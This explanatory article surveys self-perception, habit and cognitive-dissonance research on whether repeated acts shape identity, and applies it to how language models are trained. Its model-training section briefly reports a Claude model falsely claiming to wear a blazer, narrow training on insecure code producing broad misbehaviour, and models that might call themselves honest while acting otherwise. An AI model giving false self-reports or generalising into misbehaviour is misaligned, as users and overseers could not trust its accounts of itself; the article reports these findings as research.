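# Self-perception, habituation and the claim that repeated actions shape an agent's identity

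## What it means for actions to shape identity

Several theories in psychology and philosophy hold that people become, or come to see themselves as, what they repeatedly do. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people learn their own attitudes partly by watching their own behavior. The theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people revise attitudes that clash with something they have done. Aristotle thought that people become just or brave by practicing just or brave acts. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether anything comparable happens when companies train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These ideas all fit the slogan that actions shape identity, but they concern different changes in the agent and often differ on when a change should occur.

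Suppose a friend asks Ana to help at a food bank one Saturday, and Ana goes mainly because refusing would be awkward. She goes again the next week, and two years later, after the friend has moved to another city, she still goes most Saturdays. By then she may describe herself as someone who helps, which is a change in her beliefs about herself. She may set off for the food bank without deciding to and help more readily elsewhere, which is a change in her dispositions. She may also care whether the people in the line eat, enough to give up other things for it, which is a change in her values. Any of these changes can happen without the others. Many people think they are generous but rarely give, and Ana could keep volunteering for years while doubting that food banks do any good.

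### Attitude, habit, character and identity

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, for or against. In *The Psychology of Attitudes* (1993), Eagly and Chaiken distinguish the inner tendency to evaluate from the responses that express it. Experimenters see only the responses, usually marks on a rating scale, so any claim that someone's attitude has changed is an inference.

A trait is a stable disposition to act, feel or choose in a certain way, such as timidity or honesty. Character is the whole set of such dispositions in one agent. A habit is narrower than a trait. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, describe it as a link in memory between a context and a response, which builds up as a person repeats a rewarded action in the same setting. Once the link is strong, the setting brings the response to mind without help from the goal that first led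 the person to act. For example, Ana may reach for her coat when her alarm goes off on Saturday, even if she has no reason to go out.

Philosophers have reason to distinguish habit from character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* attributes the common belief that Aristotle equated virtue with habit to translation through Latin. Aristotle's word was *hexis*, an active condition in which a person holds steady and chooses an act knowingly and for its own sake. The article illustrates mere habit with a story about the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly trained him to lecture from one corner of the room by smiling and nodding whenever he moved toward it. Skinner acquired a habit, but nobody would say that his character had changed.

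Self-concept is what an agent believes about its own traits, attitudes and identity, whether or not the beliefs are true. Identity here means the part of the self-concept that a person treats as defining, such as "I am a volunteer" rather than "I sometimes volunteer". (Philosophers also use the word for whatever makes someone the same person over time, which is a separate problem.) Psychologists measure identity by asking people how they see themselves. In *The Influence of Identity Within-Person and Between Behaviours* (Alfrey, Condie and Rebar, 2025), participants rated statements such as "I consider myself a physically active person" on a seven-point scale, once a week for up to twelve weeks. The ratings differed far more between people than from week to week in the same person. Only 27 of the 98 participants completed every survey, but the result is a reason to doubt that a few acts will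 usually change a person's identity substantially.

People's habits are only sometimes linked to their sense of identity. Verplanken and Sui (2019), in *Habit and Identity*, collected earlier findings and found that the correlation between the two varied widely. It was 0.69 for binge drinking among university students, 0.22 for blood donation, and close to zero for choice of transport. Verplanken and Sui suggest that a habit becomes part of identity mainly when it serves a goal or value that is important to the person. In their own experiment, habits and ratings of the "true self" matched more closely when participants also had to indicate which values each behavior served. None of the correlations shows the direction of influence. Seeing oneself as a committed donor may lead a person to give blood often, but giving often may also lead them to see themselves that way.

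### Inference, consistency and the training of dispositions

Three claims about how acts change the agent often run together in popular writing.

In one sense, actions shape identity because agents infer what they are like from what they do, much as an onlooker would infer it. Ana notices that she keeps going to the food bank although nobody makes her, and concludes that she must care about it. This inference directly changes her belief about herself. If her feelings were vague to begin with, her attitude may consist mostly of that conclusion.

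Another claim, about consistency, is that acting against an attitude creates pressure to change it. Suppose Ana thinks food banks are a waste of effort but has just urged her neighbors to support one. The mismatch bothers her, and she cannot take back what she said, so she warms to food banks. The inference claim does not require this discomfort.

On the claim that actions train dispositions, doing something makes a person readier to do it again, as practice does for a pianist. She doesn't have to draw a conclusion about herself or feel a conflict between her actions and beliefs. Habit is the simplest version of this claim. Aristotle goes further, arguing that the right sort of practice also changes what a person enjoys and chooses.

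Ana volunteers willingly and has no strong prior opinion, so inference and training should both make her more committed. Consistency would add to the effect if she had any doubts. We therefore learn little from watching her about which process is at work. It is easier to tell when someone forces the agent to act, or when the agent acts without thinking or already has a firm view.

If a court had ordered Ana to attend on Saturdays, her attendance would reveal almost nothing about her, so the inference claim predicts little change. Ziegler and Schlett (2016), in *An Attitude Strength and Self-Perception Framework Regarding the Bi-directional Relationship*, list free choice as one of Bem's two conditions for people to infer their attitudes from their behavior. They looked for this pattern at work in a two-wave survey of 176 people, comparing the tasks a job requires with helpful extras that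 employees may choose to do. The extras had more influence on later job satisfaction among people for whom work mattered less, but required tasks showed no such pattern. The consistency claim also predicts little change under coercion, because the court order is an external justification. It explains Ana's attendance without reference to her attitudes, so she has no mismatch to resolve.

In Wood and colleagues' account, training can form a habit even if the person did not choose the action, as long as the action brings some reward and recurs in a stable setting. Aristotle also gives compulsion a role, since parents begin by making a child act as a brave or moderate person would. But on the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, this early training only counteracts the child's existing habit of giving in to impulse, and the child must still come to choose the acts for their own sake.

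Compulsory volunteering is a fair test of part of this. In *The Effects of “Mandatory Volunteerism” on Intentions to Volunteer*, researchers followed students who had to volunteer to graduate. Students who had volunteered more in the past generally intended to volunteer more in the future, but this was not true of those who felt strongly controlled. A second study, an experiment, compared requiring students to serve with giving them a choice. Among students who had thought they were unlikely to volunteer freely, those required to serve ended with lower intentions to volunteer than those given a choice. Among the other students, the requirement made little difference. The inference claim can explain the gap between the reluctant groups, because a reluctant student who chooses to serve learns that she is more willing than she had thought, while one who is required to serve does not. The gap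 alone does not show that the requirement put anyone off volunteering.

Studies differ on this. *Involuntary Volunteerism* (2017), a study of 357 students at an urban university, found that many disliked the idea of forced volunteering, but the vast majority of those who had done it for a class supported the experience, with no sign of harm to their future intentions. The experiment is better evidence of what a requirement causes, because it compared the requirement with a free choice. But both studies measured what students intended, and neither tested whether the practice made them readier to help when an occasion arose, which is what the training claim is about.

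Acts repeated without thought are typical cases of habit, and there is strong evidence that repeating them can change what people do without changing what they value. Wood and colleagues review a classic experiment in which rats, after long training to press a lever for food, kept pressing when they no longer wanted the food. In a similar experiment with humans, hungry participants who had practiced choosing carrots in a food-choice task kept choosing them when they could have had M&Ms, regardless of their automatic liking for either. Ana could likewise become a perfectly reliable volunteer without caring about volunteering, and Aristotle would deny that she had become generous.

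What she would infer from such repetition depends on how she explains it. If she recognizes it as routine, she will infer little about what she values. But *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* raises the possibility that people attribute too many acts to deliberate intention, because planning takes conscious attention while habits mostly go unnoticed. An agent with that bias would mistake her own habits for commitments. The idea had not been properly tested when it was proposed, and at least one finding suggests the opposite. Verplanken and Sui cite a study in which students reported hourly on what they were doing, and habits were associated with poorer self-evaluations and low importance for personal goals. Thoughtless repetition should also create little pressure to be consistent, since people are unlikely to feel uncomfortable about a conflict they don't notice.

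Inference and consistency differ most when the agent already has a firm view. Bem's other condition is that the agent's inner cues are weak or ambiguous, so someone who already knows what she thinks doesn't need to infer it from her behavior. Ziegler and Schlett describe a study that tested this with donations to the environmental group Greenpeace. Researchers measured people's attitudes to Greenpeace and how much it mattered to them, gave them a chance to donate a week later, and then measured their attitudes again. When Greenpeace mattered to people, their earlier attitudes better predicted whether they donated. When it mattered little, donating had a stronger effect on their later attitudes, making them more favorable than before.

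Consistency predicts the reverse for an act that goes against the firm view, because a clear opinion makes the clash harder to ignore. Greenwald (1975) set the two predictions side by side. Remind people of their initial attitude before measuring the change, and dissonance theory expects them to move more, while self-perception theory expects them to move less. (When the act agrees with the firm view there is no clash, and neither theory expects much.)

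Training can change people even when they have a firm view of themselves. According to Wood and colleagues, explicit goals are poor predictors of strongly habitual behavior, although people can override a habit when they have enough motivation and opportunity. So Ana might still insist that she is not the charitable type even though she goes to the food bank every Saturday, in which case her self-concept would lag behind her dispositions.

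### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next piece of text. Most of the weights are set in pre-training, when the developer's software has the network predict the next piece of a real document, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, slightly adjusts every weight to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of pieces. To predict well, the network has to learn a good deal about whoever is writing or speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Continuing the story sensibly requires some model of what each of them believes and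 wants. The paper uses the word "persona" for a character that the network can represent in this way and speak as.

Post-training turns this general predictor of text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example replies, which the model usually did not write, and adjust the weights to make such replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human raters' preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Post-training can outweigh a large difference in size. UT Austin's lecture slides *How models are made* cite a comparison in which raters preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and no such training. Only reinforcement learning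 works on something the model itself did, which matters for comparisons with people because supervised fine-tuning is more like drilling an actor in someone else's lines.

Both stages change the weights, and the change carries over into every later conversation. Text in the context window, which is whatever the model can read at one time, alters the network's activity while the model is processing it but, as UT Austin explains, leaves the weights unchanged. The context window includes the model's own earlier replies, so a model can respond to what it has just "done" in a conversation much as Ana can look back on her Saturdays. That influence ends with the conversation unless someone supplies the text again. The effects of training last, but the model normally keeps no transcript of the training episodes to look back on. A claim that a model's acts shape its identity could therefore concern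 either process, and evidence about one does not settle the claim about the other.

"Self-model" is also ambiguous. It can mean a model's statements about itself, which are easy to collect but sometimes plainly false. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. "Self-model" can also mean a representation inside the network that affects what the model does. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that are strong when a model processes text by people being sarcastic, secretive or sycophantic, and artificially adding those patterns makes the assistant behave in the same ways. These experiments show that a represented trait can drive behavior. It is harder to establish whether the network represents the trait as its own, and a model could in principle describe itself as honest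 while something else inside it governed how it acts.

The question has become pressing for language models because training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated settings. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) take this effect as support for the view that post-training draws out one of the many characters a model learned in pre-training. Developers have also begun to take this possibility into account. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, warns that training on even narrow behavior often has broad effects on a model's understanding of who it is.

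## Self-perception theory: people infer their attitudes from their behavior

Daryl Bem presented self-perception theory in a 1967 article in *Psychological Review* and reduced it to two postulates in a 1972 chapter. The first is that people come to know their own attitudes, emotions and other inner states partly by inferring them from their behavior and the circumstances in which it occurs. The second is that, to the extent that their inner cues are weak, ambiguous or hard to interpret, people are in the same position as an outside observer, who must rely on those outward signs.

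Bem's example was brown bread. A man who wonders whether he likes it may conclude that he does because he is always eating it, and his wife would conclude the same for the same reason. Bem claimed that people learn about their internal states only partly in this way. He did not deny that a person with a toothache knows it without watching himself wince. His theory is about states that people feel less distinctly, and he thought many attitudes were among them.

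The idea came out of B. F. Skinner's account of how children learn words for private states. A parent can teach a child the word "red" by pointing to red things, but can't point to the child's stomach ache, so the parent teaches that word by relying on public signs, such as crying or a hand on the belly. Bem suspected that adults still rely on outward signs more than they realize when they report their attitudes.

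Skinner also distinguished remarks prompted by how things are from remarks made to get something. Listeners give less weight to a salesman's praise of a car than to a neighbor's. Bem proposed that people discount their own words in the same way when they can see a reward or an order behind them. The theory's other condition is therefore that the act has no sufficient external justification. Bem tested the idea in 1965 with colored lights. Participants answered questions about themselves, truthfully under one light and falsely under the other. They then declared cartoons funny or unfunny under one of the two lights. Their later ratings matched these statements more closely if they had made them under the "truth" light. The lights were unrelated to the cartoons and changed only how believable participants found their own words.

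### A dollar for saying that a dull task was fun

Bem made his case mainly by reinterpreting an experiment designed to test cognitive dissonance. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) recruited 71 male students at Stanford and gave each an hour of tedious tasks. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of twelve spools, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said that his usual assistant had failed to come in. He offered some students $1 and others $20 (more than $200 in today's money) to take the assistant's place and tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The "next participant" was an undergraduate working for the researchers. A control group did the tasks but didn't speak to a next participant.

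Afterwards, an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from -5 to +5. The interviewer did not know what any student had been paid and claimed to be surveying the quality of the department's experiments. The control group averaged -0.45. Students paid $20 averaged about the same, -0.05, while those paid $1 averaged +1.35. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the two paid groups about 3% of the time.

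Dissonance theory holds that a dollar was too little to justify the lie, so the students relieved their discomfort by coming to like the tasks. Bem's explanation doesn't involve discomfort. A student who praised the tasks for $20 can attribute his words to the money, so he infers nothing from them about whether he liked the tasks. If he did it for a dollar, he can't attribute his words to the money as easily, and he concludes that he must have found the tasks fairly interesting.

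Festinger and Carlsmith tested a rival explanation, that the $1 students had argued harder and so persuaded themselves. Two raters who did not know the payments scored secret recordings of the conversations and found the $20 students, if anything, slightly more persuasive. The exclusion of eleven students is a bigger worry. The researchers dropped seven from the $1 condition and four from the $20 condition, which left twenty in each group. Two of the seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring. They were likely to give low ratings, so leaving them out may have raised the $1 average, and a couple of people can matter in groups this small. Rijsman, a social psychologist at Tilburg University, recalled in 2023 that his first job as an experimenter, in the 1960s, was a replication of this study, and that it failed.

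### What outside observers can reproduce

If people are in an observer's position, observers with the same outward information should arrive at the same ratings. Bem tested this in his 1967 article and called the method interpersonal simulation. He had 75 undergraduates listen to a recording about a student named Bob Downing, who had done the two tasks. A control group heard only that and estimated how Bob would rate the tasks. The others also heard that Bob had accepted $1 or $20 to tell a woman that the tasks were fun, and then heard a recording of him telling her.

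| Condition | Participants' own ratings (Festinger and Carlsmith) | Observers' estimates (Bem) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tasks only | -0.45 | -1.56 |
| Praised them for $1 | +1.35 | +0.52 |
| Praised them for $20 | -0.05 | -1.96 |

The observers rated the tasks lower than the participants had in every condition, but they also rated the $1 condition well above the other two. The observers had not lied to anyone, so they had no discomfort to relieve. Bem could fairly conclude that the observable facts of the experiment are enough to produce its result.

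The simulation cannot establish that the participants reached their answers by the same route as the observers. Someone looking out of a window may infer from the umbrellas that it is raining, while the people under them know it because they can feel the drops. In 1968 Russell Jones and several colleagues raised a version of this objection. Bem's listeners had never learned what Bob thought of the tasks before he praised them, whereas the real participants had just spent a boring hour doing them. When Jones and his colleagues told observers the actor's initial opinion, the pattern disappeared.

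Bem and Keith McConnell replied in a 1970 paper that the participants may not have had that information either. Students whose attitudes had shifted after they wrote an essay misremembered their earlier attitudes as matching the new ones. This finding is also compatible with dissonance theory, since forgetting an old opinion would remove the conflict with it. Greenwald concluded a few years later that nobody could derive flatly contradictory predictions from the two theories, because neither specified precisely enough what people have in mind at the time.

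Another difficulty is that observers in Wegner and Finstuen's (1977) simulation made different inferences depending on whether they were attending to the actor or to the actor's situation. A theory that puts people in the observer's place therefore also has to specify what they are attending to.

Better evidence about people themselves comes from changing which of their own acts they notice. Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin did this in 1981. Most people will agree that they *occasionally* do some environmentally friendly thing and deny that they *frequently* do it. By choosing the adverbs, the researchers led some participants to report a series of green acts and others a series of careless ones, though both groups had presumably behaved much alike. Participants whose views on the environment were poorly worked out then described themselves as more or less environmentalist to match. Those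 with consistent views did not change how they described themselves. Nobody had lied, taken money or agreed to a request, so dissonance does not easily explain the result, and the effect appeared only where Bem's first condition held. The shift was measured only a few minutes later and may not last.

### How much an act should change the odds

Bem's two conditions fall out of a standard rule for revising beliefs, Bayes' theorem. Write *C* for the hypothesis that a person cares about some cause, and *a* for something she does. Then

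$$\frac{P(C \mid a)}{P(\text{not } C \mid a)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(a \mid C)}{P(a \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that she cares once we know what she did. The first term on the right is the prior odds, the odds that she cares before we know what she did. The last term, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the act if she cares divided by its probability if she doesn't.

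Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana has no idea whether she cares about a campaign to save a local library, so her prior odds are even. She passes a stall and signs the petition, though nobody urged her to. If people who care sign in such conditions with probability 0.6, and people who don't care with probability 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The odds are now 3 to 1 that she cares, a probability of 75 percent. Suppose instead that her manager hands the petition around a meeting and watches everyone sign. If those who care sign with probability 0.95 and those who don't with probability 0.90, the ratio is about 1.06, and the odds hardly move from even. This external justification makes people likely to sign whatever their attitude, so Ana can infer little about her own attitude from signing.

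Some actions are still informative under pressure, however. If she refuses at the meeting, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.10, which halves the odds. Walking past the unattended stall would also have halved them, with a ratio of 0.4 / 0.8.

The condition about weak inner cues corresponds to the prior odds. If Ana was already nearly sure she didn't care, and put the odds that she did at 1 to 99, signing freely would raise them only to 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3 percent. She would look for another reason why she had signed.

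By this formula, compliance in the $1 experiment was weak evidence that a student liked the tasks, because nearly everybody complied. Of the 27 students whom Festinger and Carlsmith asked to lie for a dollar, one refused and two told the woman the truth, so 24 did as the experimenter wanted. Suppose that half the students had liked the tasks and that every one of those complied. Then about 78 percent of the students who disliked the tasks must have complied too, and the likelihood ratio was at most about 1.3. A student who knew these figures should hardly have revised his opinion at all. If the $1 students did infer their attitudes from their behavior, they underestimated how hard it is to say no to an embarrassed experimenter. Observers regularly make the same mistake. In a 1967 study, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro, and readers attributed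 pro-Castro views to the writers of favorable essays even after learning that the writers had no choice of side. The formula is a standard for what people should infer, and the experiments suggest that people infer more than they should from behavior under pressure.

Repeated acts can quickly add up to strong evidence of an attitude, provided they are independent once we fix whether the person holds it. Suppose the odds that Ana cares about the library start out even, and she freely signs five petitions for it. If each signature triples the odds, they reach 243 to 1. Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that one signature makes the next more likely only through her caring, which is often false. Suppose instead that after she signs once, the same volunteer greets her by name every Saturday, and she signs whatever he holds out with probability 0.9 whether or not she cares. Every signature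 after the first then has a ratio of 1, so the odds are still 3 to 1 after a hundred signatures. In general, the ratio for each new act has to take the earlier acts as given, and a habit or a standing arrangement can bring it so close to 1 that the act adds almost no evidence.

Acts under pressure add up too, but slowly. It would take about twenty signatures in her manager's meetings to equal one at the stall, and only if the pressure were somehow fresh on each occasion. An agent who treats each repetition as new evidence, when all of them have one cause, will become very sure of itself on the strength of a single choice. (The same caution applies to the many similar examples that developers use to train a language model.)

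### Small favors and large ones

The best-known evidence that a single act can change later conduct is the foot-in-the-door effect, the tendency of people who have granted a small request to grant a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated it in 1966. A caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, to answer a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could come to the house and spend two hours going through the cupboards to list every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of women who had received no earlier call and 33 percent of those who had agreed to the soap survey but never got the questions.

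In their other experiment, the large request was to put a big, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Only about 17 percent of residents agreed when they had received no earlier request. Of those who had accepted a tiny safe-driving sign two weeks before, 76 percent agreed. So did almost half of those who had signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, even though the petition had nothing to do with driving and a different person had asked them to sign it. Freedman and Fraser suggested that residents had begun to see themselves as people who support good causes. They did not measure how the residents saw themselves, so this remained a guess.

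Later researchers found a much smaller effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis, put the correlation between the earlier request and later compliance at 0.17 even in favorable conditions. If about half of all people comply, that is a difference of about 17 percentage points. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes attempts to repeat the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. The procedure worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. The researchers also say that no one has since obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

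The meta-analysis found mixed support for self-perception theory. The effect depended on whether people had received an incentive for the first favor, as the theory predicts, since people can attribute a paid favor to the payment rather than to their own attitudes. The theory also predicts a link between the effort of the first favor and later compliance, because a more effortful favor should reveal more about the person who does it, but this link did not appear.

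Dolinski (2009) raised an objection that laboratory experiments tend to obscure. The self-perception account treats the two requests as though nothing happened in between, but his two studies showed that people ordinarily face several requests a day and refuse some of them. A person who signs a petition on Monday and refuses three other requests by Wednesday has evidence both for and against being someone who agrees to requests, and it is unclear why the petition should count for more. One reply is that people don't tally their responses this way and that the experimenter's request is more memorable than most. Another is that self-perception is only part of the explanation. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the research and concluded that several processes contribute, including conformity, commitment and a wish to be consistent, and that some of them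 can make people more likely to refuse.

Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, measured how people saw themselves as well as whether they later helped, which comes considerably closer to testing Bem's theory than only counting who agreed to a larger request. They asked people to sign a petition about homelessness and paid some of them $1 for it. The paid signers rated themselves as less altruistic than the unpaid signers, and two days later fewer of them agreed to help with a food drive. Telling people that they were helpful raised both their self-ratings and their later help. These results fit Bem's theory, but they do not prove that the change in self-concept caused the change in helping, since the payment could also have affected later help in some other way, such as by making charity feel like a transaction.

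### Rewards for what children already enjoy

In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reasoned that people rewarded for an activity they already enjoyed might conclude that they were doing it for the reward, and lose interest when the rewards stopped. They called this overjustification, because the reward provides an external justification that the activity didn't need. They tested the idea on 51 nursery-school children who had shown that they liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some children drew to win a "Good Player" certificate, others got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and the rest got nothing. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out again during free play, and hidden observers timed the children. Those who had been promised a certificate spent 8.6 percent of their time drawing, about half as much as those who had received nothing (16.7 percent)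 or a surprise certificate (18.1 percent).

The surprise group makes the design neat. Those children received the same prize, but it could not have been their reason for drawing, and their interest did not decline.

Even so, the result fits self-perception theory less well than textbooks tend to suggest. The researchers had picked children with a strong interest in drawing, and according to the theory, people with clear inner cues don't need to infer their attitudes from their behavior. The size of the drop is also a problem. A child is likely to draw for a prize whether or not he enjoys drawing, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and he should conclude that he likes drawing about as much as before. For interest to fall by half, the children would have to give one recent episode more weight than all the drawing they had done for fun. Edward Deci had found similar effects in college students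 paid to solve puzzles, but he explained them differently. He thought that a reward feels like an attempt at control, and that the loss of autonomy makes the activity less enjoyable, whatever people conclude about their tastes.

The finding started a long dispute, largely because schools and employers rely on rewards. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and found no general harm. Interest fell only when people expected a tangible reward and got it simply for doing the task. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. Expected tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the activity by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what they had to do to earn them. Praise increased that time by 0.33 standard deviations. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko pointed out in 2001 that rewards tend to raise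 interest in dull tasks, which is reasonable because people have no initial interest in them to lose.

The two sides disagreed largely about how far to generalize. Both accept that promising a prize for merely taking part in something enjoyable can lower interest in it, as happened in the nursery school. Bem's theory is about what people believe about themselves, so it should account for their reports at least as well as their behavior. But in the 1999 analysis, rewards for taking part lowered people's reported interest in the activity by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for the time they spent on it.

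### Costly sharing and trait labels

Preschoolers are useful for testing self-perception theory because their views of themselves are still forming. In *Giving Preschoolers Choice Increases Sharing Behavior*, Chernyak and Kushnir (2013) introduced three- and four-year-olds to a sad puppet. Some children chose between giving the puppet a sticker and keeping it, others chose between giving it and seeing it thrown out, and a third group was told to give it. Most children in every group gave the sticker to the puppet. They then met a different puppet and decided how many new stickers to share with it. Those who had given away a sticker they could have kept shared more. *Inferring One's Own Prosociality Through Choice*, a conference paper on the same work, reports a second experiment that replicated the result.

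The order of the likelihood ratios matches the results. A selfish child will share when told to, and will also give away a sticker that would otherwise be thrown away, but is less likely to give away one she could keep. Chernyak and Kushnir concluded that only giving up a sticker she could have kept gives a child much reason to think that she likes to share. The effect also depends on free choice in particular, because children who were told to share performed the same act and got the same practice at giving.

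However, the children's view of themselves is inferred from how many stickers they gave. They may have shared again because sharing had felt good. *Motivation Counts* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found that three- and five-year-olds in China were happier when they shared of their own accord than when the other child had helped earn the reward and so had a claim to it, although they shared more under that obligation. If giving freely is more enjoyable than giving out of obligation, ordinary reward learning would make children who gave freely more willing to give again, without their drawing any conclusion about their own character.

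Adults can also tell children what to infer about themselves from their behavior. In experiments that Joan Grusec and Erica Redler published in 1980, children won marbles in a game and gave some of them to poor children at an adult's prompting. The adult told some of the children that they were the kind of person who likes to help others, and told others that giving the marbles was a nice and helpful thing to do. Among eight-year-olds, both remarks encouraged more giving immediately, but the remark about character had more effect in new situations, including a chance to make things for hospital patients a couple of weeks later. The remark about character made no lasting difference to five-year-olds, perhaps because they do not yet think of people as having stable characters. For ten-year-olds, praise for the act worked just as well.

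These experiments test only the second half of the process that Bem's theory is often taken to explain. They suggest that people's beliefs about their own character can change what they do, but the children did not have to infer those beliefs from their behavior, because an adult stated them. The label may also have worked as a polite instruction, by letting the child know what the adult expected next time. Even the wording of a request can have this sort of effect. In a 2014 study of 149 children aged three to six, Christopher Bryan, Allison Master and Gregory Walton found that children invited to "be a helper" helped more than those invited "to help".

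A child who takes her actions as evidence of what she is will take her failures as evidence too, so a label like "helper" can backfire. In 2018, Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues tested both wordings with 139 four- and five-year-olds, and this time some of the children's efforts went wrong, as when they spilled the milk they were trying to pour. After such setbacks, the children who had been asked to "be helpers" felt worse about helping and did less of it than the children who had been asked to help.

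## Cognitive dissonance: people change their attitudes to fit their behavior

Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957, ten years before Bem's rival account. He used "cognition" to mean anything a person knows or believes, including about their own behavior. Two cognitions are dissonant when the opposite of one follows from the other. Festinger held that dissonance is uncomfortable and that, much like hunger, it can be mild or severe and drives people to relieve it.

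People can rarely undo what they have done, so their attitudes tend to change instead. For example, someone on a diet who has just eaten an enormous dinner may decide that he never needed to lose weight, or that life is too short for dieting.

Psychologists often write the strength of dissonance as a ratio:

$$\frac{D}{D + C}$$

Dissonance is given by the ratio *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is the sum of the cognitions that conflict with the act and *C* is the sum of those that support it, each weighted by its importance. An external justification, such as payment, reduces dissonance by adding to *C*. For the students who praised a dull task for $1 or $20, suppose, with invented numbers, that the memory of boredom has a weight of 6. If $1 has a weight of 2, the dissonance is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. If $20 has a weight of 18, it is 6/(6 + 18), or 0.25.

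Festinger meant the theory to cover far more than behavior. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, recall his example of a person who stands in the rain and doesn't seem to be getting wet. He also used the theory to explain why, after a 1934 earthquake in India, rumors that terrible disasters were coming spread among people who had felt the shock but suffered no damage.

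Experimenters soon focused on people's acts, and then on whether people had chosen them. In 1965 Milton Rosenberg paid students at Ohio State University to write in favor of an unpopular position, and those who were paid more changed their attitudes more, the reverse of what Festinger predicted. Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones suspected that Rosenberg's students had not felt free to refuse. In 1967 they varied that freedom and found the pattern Festinger predicted only when students could decline. The standard induced-compliance experiment then came to vary choice instead of money. Everyone writes an essay against their own view, but the experimenter reminds half of them that they may refuse and tells the other half to begin. Researchers have since tried this experiment on the language model GPT-4o.

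### Consistency or self-esteem

Elliot Aronson, a former student of Festinger's, argued in 1968 that dissonance is strong only when an act conflicts with a person's self-concept. The textbook A First Look describes this conflict as psychological rather than logical inconsistency. In Aronson's account, lying for a dollar bothers a student because he thinks of himself as honest and sensible. Claude Steele thought that people protect a more general self-image, which A First Look describes as one of "moral and adaptive adequacy".

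These accounts differ on what can relieve the discomfort. In Aronson's account, the student has to reconcile the lie with his view of himself as honest, perhaps by deciding that the task was fun. In Steele's, he can leave the lie as it is and remind himself of something else he is proud of. Steele and Thomas Liu reported in 1983 that people who affirmed themselves in this way changed their attitudes less after writing an essay. Aronson's account also implies that bad behavior conflicts most with the self-image of people who think well of themselves, while Steele saw high self-esteem as a resource that helps people cope with dissonance.

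Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio proposed a further revision in 1984, in which dissonance comes from feeling responsible for a bad outcome. Someone who freely writes an essay she disagrees with should feel no dissonance if she believes nobody will read it.

Greenwald and Ronis had already complained that such revisions amounted to a different theory. Festinger's example of staying dry in the rain no longer counted as dissonance, because nobody is responsible for it. The revisions had also replaced the clash between "I believe this" and "I argued against it" with one between "I caused harm" and "I am a good person who doesn't do such things". Psychologists had been writing about that kind of self-defense since the 1940s. Greenwald and Ronis asked whether anyone had shown the original theory to be wrong. *Cognitive dissonance theory after 50 years of development* (Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones,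 2007) reviewed evidence against each revision and sided with Festinger. In one 1996 experiment, for instance, people changed their attitudes even though their act had no bad consequences.

Which version is right matters a good deal for the claim that actions shape identity. On Aronson's account, the student changes his opinion of the task to protect his self-concept as an honest person. Bem's theory includes no such defense, so a person who notices herself lying should conclude that she is less honest than she thought.

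### Blaming a pill

Greenwald had argued that comparing attitudes could not decide between Festinger's theory and Bem's. Only Festinger's theory requires discomfort, so researchers began to manipulate discomfort instead.

In *Dissonance and the pill*, Zanna and Cooper (1974) gave 77 male first-year students a pill, supposedly for a separate experiment. They led some students to expect that it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it would have no side effects. The students then wrote an essay against their own views. Some had a free choice about writing it, and others did not. In Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching version of the procedure, the essay argues for banning inflammatory speakers from campus.

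Students who expected no side effects changed their attitudes more under free choice, as usual. This difference almost disappeared among those who expected to feel tense, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort and had no reason to reconsider their opinions. The difference grew among those who expected to feel relaxed, who had even more reason to think something was wrong if they felt uneasy despite taking a calming pill.

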